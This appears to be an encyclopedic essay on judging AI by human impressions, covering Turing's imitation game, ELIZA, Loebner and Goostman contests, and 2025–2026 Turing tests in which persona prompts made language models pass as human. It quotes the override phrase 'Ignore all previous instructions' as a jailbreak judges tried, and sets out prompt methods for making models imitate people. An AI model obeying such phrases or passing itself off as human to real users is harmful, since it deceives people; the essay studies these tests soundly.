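# Human judgement as a measure of AI: how convincing behaviour misleads evaluators, and how researchers test beyond it

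## How human judgement became a yardstick for machine intelligence

In the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), human judgement means using people's impressions of a system to measure it. Someone talks with a program, reads what it wrote or works with it for a month, and forms an opinion of how human, clever or useful it is. Researchers, companies and newspapers then treat that opinion as a measurement. The method takes few resources, and it caught on largely because it needs no theory of what intelligence is. However, a program can impress people for reasons that have little to do with what it can accomplish.

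People judge machine intelligence in three different ways. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a hidden machine from a hidden person by written conversation. This measures human-likeness, or how closely a system's behaviour resembles a person's, and a machine could do well at it while being very poor at almost everything else. People also rate answers by reading two replies to the same question and picking the better one, usually knowing that a machine wrote both. Finally, they estimate ability or usefulness from experience, as when a programmer reports that an assistant saves her an hour a day. Each kind of judgement can fail independently. A judge may correctly identify a machine whose answers are better than any person's, a reader may prefer a fluent but false answer, and the programmer may have guessed the hour without timing her work.

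Most of the systems that people now judge in these ways are large language models (LLMs), programs trained to predict text, which can then converse, write and carry out tasks. A user steers an LLM with a prompt, the text that the model responds to, such as a question, instructions or a document. The usual alternative to asking people for their impressions is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the results. A benchmark is meant to measure capability, or what a system can do. In 1950 there were few computers and no benchmarks for machine intelligence, and people argued about whether a machine could think at all.

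### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He thought the question was too vague to be worth answering. He pointed out that if the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" settled the matter, an opinion poll could answer it, which he called absurd.

Turing first describes the imitation game with three human players, then replaces one of them with a machine. In the first version, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong identification. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the real woman doesn't help because the man can say the same. Both type their answers so that their voices don't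 identify them. In the second version, the machine takes the man's place.

Turing's criterion is whether the interrogator decides wrongly as often when a machine plays A as when a man does. For example, if interrogators are wrong in 40 games out of 100 when a man plays A, a machine plays satisfactorily when they are wrong in about 40 out of 100 with the machine as A. The man's success rate is what researchers now call a human baseline, the result people get on the same test under comparable conditions. Turing attached no time limit or pass mark to this criterion. Later in the paper he restates the game with a man playing B, which brings it closer to the version most people know, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

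Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of around 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Many people have since turned this forecast about engineering into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of judges in five minutes. But a machine is indistinguishable from a person only if a given judge, under given conditions, cannot tell the two apart better than by guessing. An interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time is doing much better than chance, so a machine that only just fulfilled the forecast would still be distinguishable from a person.

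In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness waits about thirty seconds and gives 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, it suits the game, because a machine that replied instantly and correctly would give itself away. Turing recognised that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but lose because it did it so differently from a person, and he called this objection a very strong one. He replied only that the objection need not trouble us if a machine did play well. Losing the game therefore shows little about a machine's intelligence, and philosophers still dispute what winning shows.

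It is also odd that Turing refused to settle a question by poll and then proposed a game that polls interrogators (he imagined using several and compiling statistics). But the interrogators' answers can be checked, because whoever runs the game knows who each player is. When people rate answers or report how much a program helps them, there is no built-in check, so someone has to find an independent measure. Even in the game, the check only shows whether interrogators identified the players correctly, not how intelligent the players are.

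### ELIZA and its fifty keywords

Joseph Weizenbaum, who later wrote ELIZA, the first program to hold a conversation that people took seriously, was already suspicious of artificial intelligence in 1962. That year, while a programmer at General Electric, he published a short article called "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a simple strategy for the board game gomoku. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) reproduces the article's opening attack on the field. Weizenbaum argued that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool some observers for some time, and that their success can be scored by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the length of time they stay fooled. On that measure, a program that fools 60 per cent of people for ten minutes beats one that fools 90 per cent for five. Later contests worked roughly this way, though Weizenbaum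 meant the measure as a jibe.

By 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had written a program called ELIZA. Weizenbaum (1966) said in *ELIZA* that he wanted to explain the program so plainly that its magic would crumble. ELIZA reads a typed sentence, looks for a word it has rules for, and rearranges the sentence into a reply. The words and rules are in a separate file, called the script. The most famous script imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's remarks as questions.

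In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum works through how the program answers the sentence "You are very helpful". The program scans the sentence from left to right, looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords, and finds one, "you". During the scan it also swaps second person for first, so the text becomes "I are very helpful". In the decomposition step, it tries the templates attached to "you" in order. The template (0 I REMIND YOU OF 0), in which each 0 stands for any number of words or none, doesn't fit. The template (0 I ARE 0) does, and it splits the text into four pieces: an empty one, "I", "are" and "very helpful". In the reassembly step, the program takes the current reply pattern from that template's list, WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4, where the 4 stands for the fourth piece. It prints "What makes you think I am very helpful", then advances a counter so that the next sentence of this form gets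 a different reply.

The words "very helpful" pass from input to output untouched. A user who typed "You are very purple" would get the same service.

A few refinements sustain the illusion for longer. Keywords have ranks. "Everybody" outranks "I", because people who complain about everybody usually have someone in mind, and the program can then print a question about who that is. When a sentence's top keyword is "my", the program stores a reworked copy. If a later message contains no keyword, the program can print that copy or a stock reply such as "Please go on". At the end of the paper's sample conversation, the user types the single word "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come here, which she had mentioned near the start. The reply reads like insight into her situation because the program has reused her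 earlier remark. The largest dictionary anyone had tried by then held about fifty keywords.

Giving the program the role of a therapist also made it more convincing. Weizenbaum observed that if you tell a psychiatrist you went for a long boat ride and he answers "Tell me about boats", you assume he has a purpose in asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. The speaker supplies the background knowledge and reasoning but credits them to the listener.

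### What the users did

Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some people who tried ELIZA were "very hard to convince" that it was not human. In a better-known story, his secretary, who knew it was a program because she had watched him work on it for months, asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects his accounts of this, including the one in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He concluded in that book that very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was shocked that people confided in ELIZA and also, according to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, that therapists proposed automated therapy and that people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language.

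His conclusions in the 1966 paper were cooler and, to my reader's purposes, more useful.

ELIZA showed how easily a program can create and maintain an illusion of understanding. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, thought this was dangerous because people were increasingly basing decisions on computer output. He argued that a better test of understanding was the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one has heard, rather than the ability to keep a conversation going. ELIZA discarded nearly everything users typed. Its success also depended on hiding its failures to understand, while a program meant to learn from people would have to reveal them.

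These accounts are weak evidence about users. The Eliza Archaeology project found that the published conversation differs from an archived version of March 1965, that it was tidied for print, and that the "young lady" in it may be a composite of several users. Nobody has established the secretary's name, and she may have wanted privacy from her employer without believing that the machine understood her. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret machines, and that he outlined such experiments but never ran them. The program can now be inspected again. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the restored version runs on code that is 96 per cent exactly as found, including its bugs. Recent Turing tests have used ELIZA as a control.

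The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies seem responsive. It can occur even when users know the program isn't a person. Shrager points out that it doesn't require a malfunction in the user either, because people assign meaning to words all the time and could not hold a conversation otherwise. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users went further and protected the illusion by avoiding questions they knew would make ELIZA talk nonsense. Turing's interrogator is supposed to seek out such questions. An impression from friendly use is therefore a different kind of evidence from a verdict after hostile questioning, even when both come from the same person.

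### Contests for the most human program

The first public Turing test, held on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston, ruled out hostile questioning. Ten judges conversed with six programs and two hidden people, and Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, paid for the prize. Shieber, who served as a referee, describes the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers knew that no program could yet pass as human in an open conversation, so they confined each contestant to one topic and forbade the judges "trickery or guile". Each judge ranked all eight contestants from least to most human and marked where they thought the machines ended and the people began.

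Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges classified it as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", a clever choice because even a non sequitur could count as on topic. Its replies also contained slips such as "therfore", and some observers credited part of its success to this imitation of human typing errors. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked it, he suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it, but the rules prohibited this.

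The judges also made the opposite mistake. Cynthia Clay, one of the two hidden people, talked about Shakespeare, and three judges took her for a machine, at least one of them because she seemed to know more about him than any human would. (Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted two such judges.) The tendency to mistake a person for a machine is called the confederate effect, because people who run these tests call the hidden humans confederates. It appeared again at the 2003 contest, where each of the two confederates got the rating "definitely a machine" from two judges, including one judge who gave it to both.

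In 1991, ten judges gave sixty verdicts on programs and got eight wrong, or 13 per cent. They also gave twenty verdicts on people and, by Shieber's count, got three wrong, or 15 per cent. The numbers are tiny, and the rules forced some of the mistakes. The organisers had told the judges to expect at least two humans, and equipment failures had left exactly two, so a judge who mistook a person for a program had to label at least one program human. Still, the judges' average rankings sensibly put both people above all six programs, so the headline about fooled humans depended on where the judges drew the line between human and program.

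A test's construct validity is the extent to which it measures what it is said to measure, and this test had little. The artificial intelligence researcher Douglas Lenat complained to Discover (1992) that restricting the questions makes it harder to tell whether anything intelligent is answering. Shieber traces the winning trick back to PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling it from real patients, but paranoid patients are often unresponsive, so unresponsive answers did not give the program away. Weizenbaum replied with a parody, a model of infantile autism that ran on an unplugged typewriter and so never answered.

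In 2014, a convenient persona again helped a program convince judges, this time without restricted topics. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the test at the Royal Society in London by convincing 33 per cent of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Goostman played a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who spoke English as a second language. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, acknowledged that the character's age made it perfectly reasonable for him not to know everything. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported that critics saw the persona as a way to mask odd replies.

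The pass mark was "more than 30 per cent", so the university had mistaken Turing's forecast for his criterion. Ten of the thirty judges took the program for a human, the minimum needed to pass, and the other twenty identified it as a machine. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* reports that the program had scored 25 per cent in 2008 and 29.17 per cent in 2012. With thirty judges, a difference of a few points could easily be luck.

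### LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the *Washington Post* that his conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's LLMs, had convinced him it had become sentient. Google had already put him on leave over the claim, which it investigated and rejected. LaMDA was far more capable than ELIZA, and it had impressed other people at Google too. Days earlier Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a research fellow there, had credited it in *The Economist* with some understanding of social relationships.

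Lemoine concluded from how the machine talked that it was sentient. He had not failed a Turing test, because he knew from the start, like Weizenbaum's secretary, that he was talking to a machine. The organisers in Boston could tell their judges afterwards who had been typing, but nobody could check Lemoine's conclusion in the same way because there was no accepted test of sentience.

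## The three-party Turing tests of 2025 and 2026

Whoever runs a Turing test can check every verdict in it, unlike Lemoine's verdict on LaMDA, which nobody could check. By 2025 LLMs could converse well enough to make the test worth running again, and Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran it with far more care than the organisers of the earlier contests. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) described two experiments in a preprint, a paper released before other researchers have reviewed it. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in a journal in May 2026, added a longer third experiment. Their claim that machines passed is much stronger than the University of Reading's was in 2014, but it depends heavily on the instructions they gave the machines.

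### One judge and two conversations

Some earlier tests of LLMs had only two parties. A judge talked to one hidden partner and said whether it was a person. In one study, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time. That number is hard to interpret, because a trusting judge will call nearly everybody human, and judges can compare the machine only with their idea of a person. In the three-party version, the judge talks to a person and a machine at once, knowing that exactly one of them is human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. If judges guessed at random, the win rate would be about 50 per cent.

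Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students from their own university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The students' average age was 21, and the Prolific group's was 39. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, wrote the first message in each, and could send one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, since an instant answer would have given it away. After five minutes at most, the judge picked the human and gave a reason. There were 1,023 usable rounds, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

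The machines were GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen wrote two kinds of prompt for the LLMs. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave the rules, recent news and details a participant would know, such as the pay or the psychology courses on offer. The other, a persona prompt, also told the model what kind of person to play, in this case a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the most successful combinations.

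The table gives the win rates.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three out of four games with the persona prompt, but lost nearly two out of three with the plain prompt, even though the plain prompt stated the goal of the game. With the plain prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA, a program that works by rearranging the user's own words.

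### Why a pass is hard to prove

Most experiments set out to find a difference, but a machine passes this test when researchers don't find one, meaning that its win rate is not reliably below 50 per cent. Scientists distrust such null results for good reason. A win rate of 50 per cent could mean that the machine is convincing, or that the judges clicked at random.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check the judges and the set-up. Judges who faced ELIZA picked the real person 77 per cent of the time, so they were paying attention and the set-up gave them enough information. This is a sensible check, but it shows only that the judges could detect a very crude opponent, not that they could have detected a subtle one.

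If a machine passes whenever its score is not significantly below chance, it can pass partly by playing few games. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won 32 of its 76 games, or 42 per cent. Guessing would produce a score that low about one time in eleven, so by the usual standard the result is not significantly below chance. The same percentage over 760 games would have been highly significant. Llama's result with the students has the same weakness, since 49 wins out of 108 could easily come from a machine that judges spot slightly more than half the time.

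The problem does not apply to GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, because its win rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups. Random clicking by judges or a small sample would not explain that result.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they must have been responding to some real difference between the machine and the people. Reversing their verdicts would have identified the machine correctly 73 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 therefore seemed more human to the judges than the human participants did, rather than indistinguishable from them. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so one person would often beat another in the same contest. They add that the human players might have matched the machine if they had also been asked to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old. Either way, judges were comparing both players with their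 own ideas of how people and machines write, and the persona matched those ideas better than most real participants did.

### Does the persona prompt amount to cheating?

The persona resembles the one that helped Eugene Goostman in 2014. Goostman's age and poor English lowered the judges' expectations, but two thirds of them still identified the program. GPT-4.5, by contrast, had to seem more human than a real person who was answering the same judge at the same time.

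Jones and Bergen also point out that every machine needs instructions of some kind. ELIZA's script came from a human author too, and an LLM with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They suspect that developers could train the same behaviour into the model, and then nobody would attribute it to a prompt. This defence of the result seems right as far as it concerns what the models can produce.

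But the persona prompt did contain knowledge of what sort of writing strikes people as human, which the models had not used on their own. In a UC San Diego news release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. The Finnish researchers described below asked a newer model to write its own persona.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

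Eight messages give a judge little evidence, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games. This time every game lasted the full fifteen minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Both LLMs passed, though GPT-5's win rate was barely above chance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

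In the five-minute games on Prolific, Llama had won 65 per cent and ELIZA 27 per cent. Both did worse with more time, as you'd expect if longer conversations help judges, but each drop is small enough to be luck. The fall from GPT-4.5's 76 per cent to GPT-5's 59 per cent doesn't show that the extra time helped, because the model changed too. Ten extra minutes may have helped the judges a little, but not enough for them to do better than chance against either LLM.

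### What the judges asked about

Turing imagined an interrogator who would ask about arithmetic, chess and poetry. Jones and Bergen classified what their judges did in the five-minute games, and a game could fall into several categories. In 61 per cent of games the judge made small talk, asking what the other player did for a living or had done that day. In half the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent included a question about knowledge or reasoning, and in 19 per cent the judge just asked whether the other player was human.

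Popular questions often worked poorly, and judges who asked about the weather or human experiences gave some of the least accurate verdicts. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because LLMs' training text is full of people describing what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on their faces, so a model can easily produce similar descriptions. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions (the standard example is "Ignore all previous instructions").

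Joseph Weintraub recommended typing gibberish as a trick against his own program in 1991, and it apparently still helps judges somewhat. However, few judges in San Diego used it, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Researchers would have to assign the trick to judges at random to find out whether it works.

The judges' reasons also had little to do with intelligence. They most often cited writing style (27 per cent) or conversational flow (23 per cent), and many said they relied on gut feeling. The more accurate verdicts tended to rest on how directly a player handled questions, or on the player not knowing something that any AI should know. Conversely, Cynthia Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare counted against her in 1991.

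Some judges thought ELIZA was the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they didn't expect an AI to be rude. That expectation was fairly accurate for modern chatbots, which companies train to be polite, but it misled them about ELIZA. Their mistake differs from the ELIZA effect because they chose the program for being so unlike the AI they knew.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test now measures human-likeness more than intelligence. In 1950, a machine would have fallen short most obviously because it couldn't do what clever people do. Judges are more likely to recognise a modern LLM because its answers show too much knowledge, so it has to appear ignorant of some things to imitate a person well.

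### A test in Finnish

The San Diego participants wrote in English, which makes up much of the text used to train LLMs. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish and registered that prediction before running a test in May 2026. They had several reasons. Less Finnish text exists for training, and spoken Finnish differs so much from the written standard that published text is a poor guide to how people chat. Finns also use AI a lot, so they might recognise its style. In earlier research where people played the same kind of game against one another, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

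Thirty-six people completed the experiment, each acting as both a judge and a hidden respondent. A judge typed a question and saw two answers, one from a person and one from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. The judge then said which answer was the human's and rated their confidence from one to four. Judges had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes.

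Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a persona prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The model produced instructions to play a Finn aged between 18 and 35 who chats casually, hesitates now and then, leaves some sentences unfinished and forgets details. The instructions also ruled out lists, textbook structure and constant friendly approval. The researchers added only a command to match the length of the human's answer. Bergen's doubt about the earlier models now looks dated, because ChatGPT 5.2 could describe how an ordinary person writes, although the researchers still had to ask for the description.

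To score the judges, the researchers counted any verdict with the lowest confidence rating as undecided and calculated an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, −1 if every judge is wrong, and about 0 if they are guessing. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, for a ratio of (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. Of the 178 verdicts on single questions, 66 were correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided, for a ratio of −0.02. The model therefore passed the test, contrary to the prediction.

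Thirty-six final verdicts are too few for a precise estimate, though. The spread that Segersven and Henttonen report is consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about −0.3 to nearly 0.4, and at the top of that range judges would be right about two times in three. The test also didn't include ELIZA, which would have helped show what the same judges could detect. A cautious reading is that Finnish gave the judges no large and obvious advantage.

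In 58 of the 178 rounds, judges relied mainly on the language of the answers, and in those rounds they were wrong considerably more often than right (a ratio of −0.35). The worst clue was colloquial Finnish, which sixteen judges cited as a sign of a human in a total of 23 rounds. They were right in two of those rounds, undecided in six and wrong in fifteen, a ratio of −0.57.

In one of these rounds, the judge asked what advice each respondent would give their ten-year-old self. One answer recommended worrying less about other people's opinions and doing the things you like even if they are embarrassing. The other recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge decided that a person had written the first answer because it lacked a comma and used a colloquial verb form. The model had written it, and its persona specified this sort of casual writing.

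When people imitate other people, language is usually the best clue, because outsiders make mistakes that members of the group notice. But language misled the Finnish judges because they assumed that a machine would write formally. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal history, with a ratio of 0.14 over 73 rounds, although judges who did this were less confident in their final verdicts. Technical probing, in which the judge looks for known habits and limits of LLMs, had the best ratio at 0.29. However, judges used it in only 24 rounds and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), so it may be no better than the other methods.

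### The tests that machines failed

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, got nearly the opposite result. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, they tried to follow Turing's 1950 paper as closely as possible. They set no time limit, and as a baseline they ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. They excluded computer science and philosophy students from the machine game because Turing later said that an interrogator should not be an expert on machines.

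In the baseline game, 16 of 37 judges (43 per cent) identified the man. A machine would pass if judges identified it no more often than that. But 36 of 37 judges (97 per cent) identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4o.

Temtsin and colleagues blame the five-minute limit for the passes other researchers reported. Their judges took 14 minutes on average to decide about the machine and 24 minutes to decide about the man, and very few finished within five. But they found no relation between the length of a game and the accuracy of the verdict. That result is weak evidence for or against their explanation, because judges stopped when they felt sure, so the easy games probably ended early.

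Machines have also failed in speech. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen to a person and reply aloud, including voice versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recorded short conversations between these systems and 28 speakers, then put the recordings in an online game, where 397 people made 2,968 judgements about whether one of the voices was human. Listeners took real people for human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese, but took the machines for human only 7 to 31 per cent of the time.

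The researchers had even made the test easier for the AI systems. They instructed the systems to play roles, such as a mother discussing exam results, and discarded recordings in which a system said it was an AI. They also evened out the pauses so that a slow connection would not reveal which speaker was an AI.

When Li and colleagues asked people to rate the recordings in more detail, the machines came close to humans on coherence and remembering what had been said. They did badly on rhythm and word stress, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or audibly breathed. Typing hides these weaknesses, which is partly why a machine can pass in a text conversation. Turing had his players type for the same reason.

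*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked 203 participants to tell human group conversations from ones written by LLMs, and found that they had a modest ability to do so. They were right 61 per cent of the time overall, and did worse against Llama 3 70B (56 per cent) than against GPT-4o (66 per cent).

Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people into three-minute group chats with small, freely available models and asked everyone afterwards who had been human. They report an accuracy of 72 per cent and describe an answer as correct only if it named every human in the room and no machine, so guessing would score 12.5 per cent. But they also report that only half of the players whom people labelled human were human. The 72 per cent would fit the other figures better if it were the share of individual labels that were right, and in that case somebody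 who called every player a machine would have scored about the same. The study's findings about the writing are more useful. People averaged about five words per message and the machines more than three times as many, while people misspelled words about twice as often.

### Which conditions change the result

The evidence is strongest for the prompt's effect, because Jones and Bergen compared the persona and plain prompts in the same experiment. The persona added 37 percentage points to GPT-4.5's win rate and 18 to Llama's. The prompt may also help explain the failure in New Zealand, where Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language while frequently making grammatical errors, which hardly resembles how a young person chats. But their model was also older than the ones that passed in San Diego, and nobody has tried both prompts on both models, so we don't know how much the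 prompt contributed to the failure.

Time matters less than the critics of the five-minute game supposed. In New Zealand, games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and the judges were right 97 per cent of the time. The longer games in San Diego lasted 15 minutes, yet the judges were right well under half the time against both LLMs. The Finnish judges had even longer and did no better than chance. Several hours or days might expose a model that passes as human for half an hour, but none of these experiments tested that.

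The medium probably matters a great deal, since the best voice system did worse than either LLM with a persona did in text. But the comparison is loose. Li and colleagues' participants listened to recordings of under a minute, one at a time, and couldn't ask questions. The recordings also came from 2025 systems, and voice systems may have improved since.

The effect of shared background is harder to assess. The San Diego students spotted the machines more often than the Prolific participants did, and Jones and Bergen suggest this was because they could ask a fellow student about slang or places to eat on campus. But the students also did better with almost every kind of question, so they may just have been sharper or more familiar with this way of writing. Even they picked GPT-4.5 over another student as the human 69 per cent of the time. Sharing a country and a language wasn't enough for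 the Finnish judges to spot the machine reliably, but belonging to a narrower community may help more. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model used the slang and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted judges' accuracy in any of their groups. In the speech test, however, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for the least familiar. Younger listeners also did better, and they probably use AI more, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference.

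A much larger experiment suggests why experience might help in some tests and not in others. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked 3,824 people to make one judgement each. Every participant read a short story about a misunderstanding, a lie or something similar, then two correct explanations of it, one by a person and one by an LLM. Half had to pick the person's explanation and half the LLM's.

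The researchers measured accuracy with a score called d′ ("d prime"), which is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling human and machine answers apart. Against GPT-4, people scored 1.36 when they looked for the machine's answer and 1.10 when they looked for the human's. Against GPT-5, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. A judge who scored 0.27 and had no bias towards the first or second answer would be right about 55 per cent of the time.

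Zhao and colleagues tested whether people struggled because they missed the differences between GPT-5's answers and human ones, or because the answers really were alike. They gave the same answers to a simple statistical classifier that used twelve features, including length, typing errors and punctuation. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93 per cent, so the answers had grown somewhat more alike, but most of the evidence was still there. GPT-5 could use that evidence when the researchers made it the judge, scoring above 2 on both tasks.

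People partly relied on an outdated clue, treating long answers as a sign of a machine. GPT-4's answers had been noticeably longer than human ones, but GPT-5's were not. People made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which now distinguished human and machine answers much better. Frequent chatbot users did adjust and were more accurate when asked to find the machine's answer, but their experience made no measurable difference when they were asked to find the human's.

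Nobody asked GPT-5 to pass for a person in this experiment, but a persona prompt could easily include instructions to make typing mistakes and leave out commas. A judge who had learned to look for tidy punctuation would then be relying on a misleading cue, like the Finns who trusted colloquial speech.

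## Block's lookup table: does convincing conversation prove intelligence?

Suppose persona prompts improved until no judge could tell a machine from a person, however long they talked. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether such a machine would have to be intelligent, in the sense of being able to think or reason at all.

### From sensible replies to a mind

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, splits the argument that a machine that passes a Turing test is intelligent into two premises: a machine that passes gives sensible replies, and anything that gives sensible replies is intelligent. Most people who reject the conclusion do so because they doubt that sensible replies are enough for intelligence.

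But we recognise minds in each other by sensible behaviour, because we can't observe other people's thoughts. You credit a stranger on a train with a mind because she talks and acts sensibly. If that evidence is good enough in her case, it seems unfair to demand more from a machine that behaves the same way. Turing argued in 1950 that anyone who refused to accept such evidence could be sure only of their own mind, and that people avoid this problem through a polite convention that everyone thinks.

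You have some evidence of a stranger's intelligence besides their behaviour. They have a brain like yours and grew up much as you did, so you can also reason from your own case. You can't do this with a machine, so you have to rely more on its behaviour. This weakens the argument from behaviour to intelligence but doesn't defeat it. If visitors from Mars traded with us, wrote for our journals and laughed at our films, few people would decide they were mindless after learning that their brains worked differently.

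### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

The Martians come from the philosopher Ned Block, who opposed the inference from convincing conversation to intelligence. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would converse perfectly and have no intelligence at all.

Block first strengthened the view he was going to criticise. Human judges may reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or be fooled by a program like ELIZA. Block thought it silly that whether a machine thinks should depend on how gullible its interrogators are, so he removed the judge from the definition. He also defined intelligence by what a system can do rather than what it does, because an intelligent person may be paralysed or pretending to be stupid. Under the resulting definition, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. Block doubted that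 anyone could define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence, but he assumed for the sake of argument that it could be done.

Block imagines a large team of programmers with a very large grant. They list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep that party's replies consistent, they might use the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. They continue this way until the hour is up.

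The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, so it meets the definition, but all it does is look up replies. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the programmers supplied all the cleverness. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of the pun and typed it in. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man may barely know the game, even though each grandmaster faces brilliant play.

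Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar idea in 1956, but philosophers now know the machine as "Blockhead". Block meant it to show that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His view still allows the Martians to be intelligent, because it rules out only one kind of inner process. He admitted that he couldn't say exactly what an intelligent process needs, but he called the missing ingredient "richness" and suggested that it might involve general principles of learning and problem solving.

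### How big the table would have to be

Judges in the San Diego Turing tests could type up to 300 characters at a time. Using only the 26 letters and the space, they could write 27³⁰⁰, or about 10⁴²⁹, different first messages. Just to store one reply to each of these, a lookup table would have to fit about 10³⁴⁹ replies into each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Most of these messages are gibberish, but the programmers can't leave them out, because typing gibberish was one of the judges' more successful tactics in San Diego. Even if the judges promised to write ordinary English, the table would not fit. Each letter in English is so predictable from the ones before it that it carries only about one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no choice. That leaves about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, plausible messages of 300 characters, which is still ten billion times the number of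 atoms in the observable universe. Each further message from the judge multiplies the total by another 10⁹⁰.

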